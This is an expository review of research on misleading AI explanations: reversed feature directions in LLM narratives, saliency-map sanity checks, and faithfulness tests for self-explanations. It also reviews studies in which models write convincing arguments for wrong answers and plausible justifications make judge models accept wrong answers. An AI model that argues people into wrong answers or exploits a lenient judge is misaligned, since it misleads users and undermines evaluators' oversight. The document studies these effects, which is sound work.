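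In 86% of the sign errors, a model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. The small models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, which is worse than chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the error affected women more often. The model got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

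Models also reverse the direction of a factor's effect when they have to justify a bad outcome. For a third of the students in one dataset, all three top features favoured passing, although the program had predicted failure. Two of the models then described strengths as risks, and wrote about past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

When the table is available, software can catch these errors before anyone reads the account. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 accounts, 30 of which had at least one error. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 which features had a wrong rank, sign or value, and asked it to revise. After two revisions, only 3 accounts still had an error, and all the signs were right. These results may look slightly better than they should, because the same extraction step both found the errors and scored the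 revisions. The method also assumes that the table is correct, and Xie and Al-Moubayed's results show that its directions in particular can be wrong.

Researchers can also ask a model for only the direction of a feature's effect. The prompt in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) names one feature and lets the model answer only "positive", "neutral" or "negative". These answers are easy to score, but they don't show whether the model would get the direction right when writing a paragraph.

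### Heat maps that look the same for different answers

Image classifiers often come with heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) printed two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They looked almost identical. Such a map shows which parts of the picture the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin also criticised publishing only the map for the correct label, since readers then can't see that the map for a wrong label would look much the same.

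In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps. With two popular methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. The new maps still correlated with the old ones when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

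The outline survived because both methods multiply by the image's pixel values, so much of what a viewer recognises comes from the photograph. The signs depended on the training, and a map that shows only absolute values omits them. This dependence shows that the original signs came from the network, but not that they were right. Among other methods, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, as they should, while those from Guided BackProp barely changed. The Guided BackProp maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network.

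### Tests that look for a word

Free-form explanations from a language model don't include attribution scores, so researchers change the input to find out what affects the answer. In the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers insert a random word into a question. If the model's answer changes, the word must have affected it, and an explanation that omits the word counts as unfaithful.

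In one question, the model must decide whether a description of people in a carriage behind four horses implies, contradicts or leaves open the statement "The horses are scrawny". The model first explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. When the researchers added the word "joyous" before "horses", it explained instead that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. This explanation passes the test because it contains the word "joyous".

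The test thus measures topical relevance, and only by whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can easily get a perfect score of 0% unfaithful by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The repetition always includes the inserted word, but it doesn't show readers which words mattered.

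Their repair, the correlational counterfactual test, also counts mentions of words that had little effect. It measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. Suppose that the probability of "leaves it open" falls from 90% to 20%, that of "contradicts" rises from 5% to 75%, and that of "implies" stays at 5%. The distance is then ½ · (0.70 + 0.70 + 0) = 0.70. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 or 0). A model can score well only by mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones, so repeating everything no longer helps.

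The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. With Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, explanations for a set of common-sense questions had the lowest unfaithfulness of three datasets, 24%, but the lowest correlation, 0.08. These explanations were wordy and repeated much of the question. The dataset with the horses had 29% unfaithfulness and a correlation of 0.41. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) later compared the tests across 62 models and found that the original test explained only 6% of the variation in the correlational one. A simpler version, which records only whether the top answer changed, explained 92%.

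None of these versions records direction. The distance uses absolute values, so it is the same whether the new word made an answer more or less likely, and a mention counts however the explanation uses the word. "The horses are joyous, so they must be scrawny" would score exactly as well as the original, though it would mislead anyone trying to predict the model's answers from it. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not penalize illogical explanations if they mention the right words. To fix this, both quantities would need a sign, showing whether the word raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer and whether the explanation presents it as a reason for or against that answer.

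### Swapping the order of two items

Reversals can also occur between a model's reasoning and its answer. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models which of two people was born first, where one place lies relative to another, and how members of a family are related. Reading the responses, they found that models asked how A relates to B sometimes work out how B relates to A, then give that relation as the answer without reversing it.

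Suppose a model is asked whether Michael Jackson was born before or after Steve Jobs. It correctly notes that Jobs was born in 1955 and Jackson in 1958, and concludes that Jobs was born before Jackson. But the answer has to start with Jackson, and the model keeps the word "before" when it reverses the names, so it writes that Jackson was born before Jobs.

Lin and colleagues list this error as one of several causes of inconsistency but give no separate rate for it. Their overall score is roughly the share of a model's comparisons that would have to be reversed for all its answers to fit one order. For the birth dates of recent figures, the score was about 1% for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and 27% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. On US cities, Llama 3 8B scored 26% for north–south comparisons but 82% for east–west ones. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of gap to negative longitudes.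 A city at −82° is east of one at −91°, even though 91 is larger than 82.

However, a low score does not rule out reversals. A model that got every east–west comparison backwards would score 0%, because its answers would form a mirror image of the map, which is perfectly consistent. Detecting that error requires comparing the answers with the real map.

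## Why people and model judges rate wrong explanations as plausible

Software can catch a reversed direction if it can check the text against a table of attributions or a map. Most explanations come without either, so developers ask people how convincing the text is, or ask a language model, which is cheaper. Both often rate wrong explanations as convincing, provided the explanations are on topic.

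### How researchers measure plausibility

According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, most studies either ask people for ratings or compare a model's explanation with one that a person wrote. The comparison has the same weakness as similarity scores, which barely change when the meaning is reversed.

Raters read the explanation, but whether they notice wrong reasoning depends a lot on what they are asked to judge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two of the five criteria were coverage (whether the explanation captures all the important information in the input) and non-redundancy (whether it leaves out irrelevant or repetitive information). Both measure topical relevance, so an explanation that reverses a relation could rank first on either. Another criterion, consistency, was whether the statements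 agreed logically with the input. Raters could catch a reversal this way, but only if they have a source text to compare.

Raters are less able to judge whether an explanation shows how a system reached its answer, because they can't see that process. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations that participants rated highest on this had no connection to the process.

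### What a reader can check without knowing the answer

There is a simple argument for expecting wrong explanations to get high ratings:

1. To see that a stated relation runs the wrong way, a reader must know the right direction or be able to work it out.
2. A reader who can do neither has to go by other things: whether the vocabulary belongs to the subject, whether the text is fluent, and whether its claims fit what the reader already knows.
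3. An on-topic reversal changes a word or two. It keeps the vocabulary, the grammar and most of the claims.
4. This reader will therefore find it about as plausible as the correct explanation.

The third step is the weakest, because a reversed explanation can conflict with what the reader already knows. Somebody who half remembers that bond prices and interest rates move in opposite directions will hesitate over explanation B. But a reader who assumes that higher interest rates must be good for bond owners will find B more plausible than A.

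People also tend to overestimate what they know. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found the same drop for government policies in three preregistered replications, but did not replicate an earlier finding that explaining a policy also softens people's views of it. These experiments tested people's own explanations, so applying them to ratings of somebody else's takes a further step, though a small one. A reader who recognises "rate", "coupon" and "price" may feel that the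 relation between them is familiar too, and never test it.

Vocabulary can raise ratings even when it adds nothing to the argument. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included a remark about brain areas that had no bearing on the logic. On a scale from −3 to 3, people without training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations −0.73 without the remark and 0.16 with it. Their ratings of the good ones barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90.

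Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found a similar preference in other sciences, such as when a biology explanation mentioned irrelevant chemistry. The bad explanations in the original experiment were circular rather than reversed, so the experiment does not directly test a case like B. But it supports the second step of the argument, since the readers evidently gave credit for vocabulary.

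### Arguments for the second-best answer

Language models can write an on-topic argument for almost any answer. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and picked a "second-best" answer to each, one they considered only slightly worse than the right one. They told a model to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. Three online raters per argument scored how convincing the answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the argument. They also scored the argument's fluency and factual correctness.

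| Model that wrote the argument | Before | After | Change | Fluency | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

Ajwani and colleagues call it adversarial helpfulness when an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny. The averages in the "before" column, from before raters read an argument, already differ by up to 0.78 between batches. The table therefore can't show that GPT-4 argues better than the other two models, because its ratings started lower and had more room to rise. The same people also rated each answer before and after reading an argument, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

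The result also depends on the choice of answers. One question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and the model had to defend "trouble". The dataset counts this as wrong, but many people would accept it without any argument. The experiment therefore shows that models can add some credibility to answers that were nearly right. It gives little evidence that they can do the same for answers that are simply false, such as "the price rises".

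Some of the high scores for factual correctness may be deserved, because an argument can consist of true statements and still reach a wrong conclusion. A second set of questions asked whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water, which clearly follows. GPT-4, told to defend the label "neutral", wrote that the second sentence was "accurate but not a comprehensive summary" of the first. That is true, but it addresses whether the second sentence includes every detail, not whether it follows from the first.

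Ajwani and colleagues had another model look for such tactics, and it found reframing of the question in more than 90% of the arguments about sentence pairs. They did not run the same check on explanations of right answers, where they expect the tactics to appear too, so the count does not show that reframing misled anybody. They also found it almost impossible to write a logical-sounding case that two sentences contradict each other when one follows from the other, so they left such pairs out.

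### Arguments for and against the same answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one rationale for each answer and one against it. Five people then rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) under each condition. The ratings without any rationale came from an earlier study.

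One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. The bedroom is "a private space" in the rationale for this answer and "a communal space shared with others in many households" in the rationale against it. The two rationales cover the same concepts but relate them in opposite ways, much like A and B.

| Questions and answer | No rationale | Rationale for | Rationale against |
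|---|---|---|---|
| Social, right answer | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Social, wrong answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| General, right answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |
| General, wrong answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |

Supporting rationales raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the general ones, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. On the social questions, a wrong answer with an argument for it scored slightly higher than a right answer with an argument against it (2.81 and 2.72).

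The first column comes from different people in an earlier study, so some of this movement towards the middle could be due to differences between the two groups of raters. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem because both come from the new study. Wrong answers scored 0.96 and 0.90 points higher with a supporting rationale than with an opposing one, even though ordinary people are as expert as anyone on these questions.

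Palta and colleagues gave 17 language models the same material. Supporting rationales raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points on average, about twice as much as for people. Ratings of right answers rose by 0.25 to 0.42 points. OpenAI's models may have favoured the rationales because an OpenAI model wrote them, but the other models' ratings of wrong answers rose almost as much.

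A model can persuade people without being good at assessing arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models swayed participants and audiences in debates, yet failed to show that they understood an argument's quality or whether it had supporting premises. People who suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical.

### Judge models and supporting text

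Developers increasingly use judge models to grade answers that come with explanations. One such judge was lenient towards reversed legal clauses in the LexFlip test, and a supporting explanation can make judges even more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer once without a justification and once with one of 80 to 100 words written by another model.

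| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer with justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separated these effects with two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers rejected, *r* the share of right answers rejected, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. Then d′ = z(*w*) − z(*r*) measures discrimination, and c = ½[z(*w*) + z(*r*)] measures strictness, with lower values for a judge that accepts more. The averages in the table give:

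```
answer alone:        d′ = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54     c = ½(−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46
with justification:  d′ = −0.533 + 1.146 = 0.61     c = ½(−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84
```

The judges became much less strict but hardly any better at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues analyzed each judge separately and found that the response criterion (c) fell by an average of 0.39, with no clear change in sensitivity (d′).

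In two control conditions, the added text made the judges stricter instead. Generic filler, which praised "key visual elements" without naming any, made them very slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from another question in the same field made all 14 much stricter, and they rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. The judges became more lenient when an explanation was on topic and supported the answer, true or not, but the mere presence of an explanation did not have this effect. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and flattery, worked no better than the plain justification. They lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7.

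The effect was not universal. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification, although Luna rejected fewer on a second dataset. Rejection rates fell by about 20 points for the open models, most of them small, and by 4 to 13 points for the other four commercial judges. Cai and colleagues kept the models' reasoning before an answer to a minimum, so the figures may overstate the problem for a strong model that is allowed to reason for longer. But on easy questions that the models answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, so being able to answer the question did not fully protect a judge.

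### Judges that overlook or repair a flaw

An answer can also be right while its explanation is bad. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write explanations with a specified flaw and then judge them in a separate prompt. In one test, the models had to give a right answer with a wrong reason, such as answering "4" to 2 + 2 because the sum is five. They recognised this flaw in their own explanations 79% of the time. In another test, the reason was true but incomplete, such as saying that 11 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it. The models recognised this flaw only 46% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%.

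Nobody checked whether the reasons were flawed, so some disagreements may come from a model that failed to write a bad reason when told to. This could explain why GPT-5, a capable model, reached only 47% agreement on right answers with wrong reasons, while the older GPT-4o reached 100%. High agreement doesn't prove that a model is a good judge either. Models with higher agreement across all twelve tests tended to repeat more mistakes from a collection of medical errors that doctors had confirmed, although this pattern appeared only between models, not within any one model.

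A judge can overlook an error because it already knows the correct version. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, asked six models whether definitions from an international standard were correct. They falsified 4,618 definitions by deleting a phrase or swapping words. The standard defines demand paging as moving pages of data from auxiliary storage "to main storage" only when a program needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a version without "to main storage", even though its own explanation described the pages as going into main memory. GPT-5.2 likewise supplied a missing phrase when paraphrasing a definition of standby redundancy, then approved the incomplete definition.

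These cases suggest that a knowledgeable reader may replace what a text says with what it ought to say, though the errors are subtle and a lenient teacher might accept both definitions. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 explanations in which Opus 4.6 had accepted a false definition. They judged that in 62% of them, the model had engaged with the problem and accepted the definition anyway.

Most of the models in this study were too strict instead. Five of the six rejected about 90% or more of the false definitions, but they also rejected 62% to 84% of the correct ones, often for invented faults. The sixth, Opus 4.6, accepted 75% of the correct definitions and 37% of the false ones. These judges saw only a definition, with no argument for it, which may be why they were much stricter than those of Cai and colleagues. A judge's strictness evidently depends heavily on the task, so its score on wrong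 explanations is hard to interpret without its score on correct ones.

### When plausibility carries information

Plausibility is still of some use as a guide to correctness. In the study by Palta and colleagues, people who had read supporting rationales for both right and wrong answers rated the right ones a full point higher. Acceptance is stronger evidence of a right answer when judges accept right answers much more often than wrong ones. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges who saw only the answer accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.33. When they also saw a justification, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3%, a ratio of 1.24. Acceptance was therefore weak evidence without a justification and slightly weaker with one. The justification also made rejection rarer but better evidence of a wrong answer, as the ratio of wrong to right answers' rejection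 rates rose from 1.8 to 2.4.

Expertise also helps people recognize bad explanations. In the experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, neuroscience experts found bad explanations no better when irrelevant neuroscience was added, and found good ones less satisfying. Students in an introductory neuroscience course were misled much as laypeople were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier bird-identification study in which misleading explanations hurt non-experts most. An average rating from a mixed group can therefore hide the fact that the experts saw the error.

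Baer and colleagues also tested whether people's ratings match their understanding. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region, meant to mark the part a simulated AI had used to sort each curve into one of two classes. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 more curves. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a weaker correlation in the others. But if the pattern is real, ratings are least informative about understanding when the explanations are faulty, which is when developers most need the ratings.

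## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Ratings measure what readers think of an explanation. To test whether the explanation improves their judgement, researchers give people a mix of right and wrong answers, show explanations to only some groups, and record which answers each group accepts. Explanations usually make people accept more answers, but it is much less clear whether they make people better at picking out the right ones.

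### Acceptance and discrimination

Let H be the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers they accept. An explanation that raises F does harm, but a higher F alone doesn't show that people have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one group sees only the answers and accepts 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A second group also sees explanations and accepts 75% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The second group accepts more of both, but H − F is 20 points for each group.

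The gap has a drawback, which is that it shrinks when both rates approach 100%. Signal detection theory, which Cai and colleagues applied to judge models, corrects for this with a simple model of the reader. Each answer makes some impression of being right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for right and wrong answers overlap. The reader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. With acceptance rates in place of rejection rates, the theory's two quantities are:

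```
sensitivity    d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion      c  = −½[z(H) + z(F)]
```

As before, z gives a share's position on the bell curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves' averages in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a reader who guesses. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means the reader leans towards accepting.

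The gap between how often a reader accepts right answers and wrong ones can shrink only because the reader becomes more lenient. A reader who accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 0.52. If the reader lowers the threshold for accepting an answer by one standard deviation, the rates become 94% and 84%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 10, but d′ is still 0.52.

Accuracy, the measure that most studies report, also depends on how often the AI is right. If a share p of its answers are right, then a person who accepts or rejects each one has

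accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

Suppose an explanation raises the share of right answers people accept (H) and the share of wrong answers they accept (F) by the same amount a. Their accuracy then changes by (2p − 1)a, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, raising H and F by 10 percentage points raises people's accuracy by 6 points, even though they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the same increase doesn't change their accuracy.

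### Exam problems that readers could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used an AI of the second kind. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, 25 per condition, and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The problems were too hard for most participants, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer.

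One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace (the text that the model wrote before answering), a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. For the first group and the one-sided group, the calculation is:

```
answer alone:   d′ = 0.264 − 0.105 = 0.16     c = −½(0.264 + 0.105) = −0.18
one-sided:      d′ = 0.643 − 0.202 = 0.44     c = −½(0.643 + 0.202) = −0.42
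```

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

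One-sided explanations and traces did make people readier to say yes, but d′ was also higher in every group that saw an explanation than in the group that saw none. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that only the two-sided version genuinely improves discrimination. By either measure, people told right from wrong about as well with the trace as with the two-sided arguments. The paper also says that only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary had the same effect.

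The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it is F/(H + F), which for the answer alone is 54.2/(60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%. False trust was lower in the other four groups, at 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. But the introduction reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. A footnote attributes the high baseline to the participants' limited knowledge, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

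The significance tests in the appendix do not support the claim, because they compare each condition only with the two-sided one, not a trace or a one-sided explanation with the answer alone. Of the twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance, two gave a p-value below 0.05. People who saw two-sided arguments were more accurate than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would pass a standard correction for twelve tests, which requires a p-value of about 0.004. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the trace and the two-sided arguments (p = 0.933).

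Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so each gap in the table would have a margin of error of 13 or 14 points even if every judgement were independent. The gap was 15 points larger with the trace than with the answer alone, but the interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to 34. Explanations may have helped these readers a good deal or not at all, but there is little sign that they made anyone worse at judging answers.

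When participants in the trace group said that the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The published percentages imply that, with traces they found helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a gap of 4 percentage points. With traces they found unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

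### Recommendations from an AI no better than its user

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) starts by pointing out that many studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but the AI in them was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made those people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, and leaving every decision to the AI would have raised it further.

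Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the review tasks, workers decided whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the other task, they answered 20 questions from the US law-school admission test, and the AI was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, kept about 100 per condition. In the review tasks, workers got a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

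The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. On beer reviews, this group was right 89% of the time, more often than the AI or people working alone (82%). Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI gave 88%, not a significant difference. On every task, no form of explanation, even one a person had written or chosen, led to significantly higher accuracy than the comparison group's.

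This flat average was made up of opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law test, explaining the recommendation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. A change in leniency alone could produce such a result, as invented figures show. Suppose that people accept 95% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, and that explanations raise these rates to 97% and 50%:

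```
before:   accuracy = 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.89     d′ = 1.90
after:    accuracy = 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.89     d′ = 1.88
```

With explanations, accuracy stays the same, people accept more of the AI's wrong answers, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changes.

For book reviews, explanations had the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, they raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after each review whether they had been correct, saw the AI make obvious errors and began to discount it.

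### More reliance without more accuracy

The explanations on reviews were highlighted words, which may persuade less than fluent prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested prose explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They gave 320 people short tables of facts and asked them to predict either whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student had passed a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or propaganda-style explanation, depending on their group. Each person made 20 predictions and learned the correct answer after each one.

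The explanations changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People relied on it most with the neutral explanation, significantly more than with the prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive version was only marginal. With propaganda, reliance fell and people took longer to decide. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. But reliance did not rise consistently with persuasiveness, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

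The AI was right about 70% of the time, so by the formula above, accepting its right and wrong predictions alike 5 points more often would raise accuracy by only 2 points. A study with 80 people per type of explanation could easily miss a gain that small, so the lack of a clear gain doesn't show that discrimination fell. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right gives better evidence. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

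A smaller share of people outscored the AI when they saw persuasive or propagandistic explanations (22.5% and 23.8%) than when they saw the prediction alone (30.0%) or a neutral explanation (31.2%), but these differences were not significant either.

### Explanations compared with the sources behind them

All of these comparisons are between readers who get an explanation and readers who don't, but a reader could also look at the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. Sixteen people saw only the claims. Three other groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw a contrastive explanation, in which ChatGPT argued side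 by side that the claim was true and that it was false.

ChatGPT's single explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read them were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read the passages and 59% for those who had neither. Explanation readers took 1.0 minute per claim, while passage readers took 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

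Each claim was either true or false, so a reader who was wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with it. Accuracy of 35% on those claims means that readers accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Converting all the figures in this way gives acceptance rates for every group. (People who saw only the claim, only the passages, or the contrastive explanation never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so their rates show how often they happened to agree with it.)

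| Shown with the claim | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 | 0.76 | −0.23 |

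Si and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on explanations, and the criterion of −0.76, which indicates a bias towards agreement, supports this. But people who read the explanation were also better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than people who saw only the claim. People who read the passages were at least as good at this and much less biased towards agreement, though they took more than twice as long.

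These numbers are rough because ChatGPT was wrong on only four or five of each person's claims, and with 16 people in a group, the margin of error on agreement with wrong verdicts is about 11 points. The order of the last four rows by d′ could easily change if the study were repeated. The study also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, so readers may have been following the word "false" at the start of the text as much as the argument after it. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with the bare answer, as in the exam experiment.

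### Arguments on both sides

Compared with a single explanation, the contrastive version lowered agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts from 65% to 44% and with its right verdicts from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. Sensitivity stayed almost the same (0.74 and 0.76), while the criterion moved from −0.76 to −0.23, so the main effect was to make people less ready to agree. This lowered overall accuracy because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. People lost about 0.78 × 14 = 11 points on the claims it got right and gained about 0.22 × 21 = 5 points on the others. The same changes in agreement would have raised accuracy if the AI had been wrong most of the time.

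The exam problems show a similar shift. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw one-sided explanations, but also fewer right ones. They were much less lenient, and their d′ was somewhat higher (0.54 against 0.44), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's top two choices, and found no significant difference in accuracy from explaining only the first.

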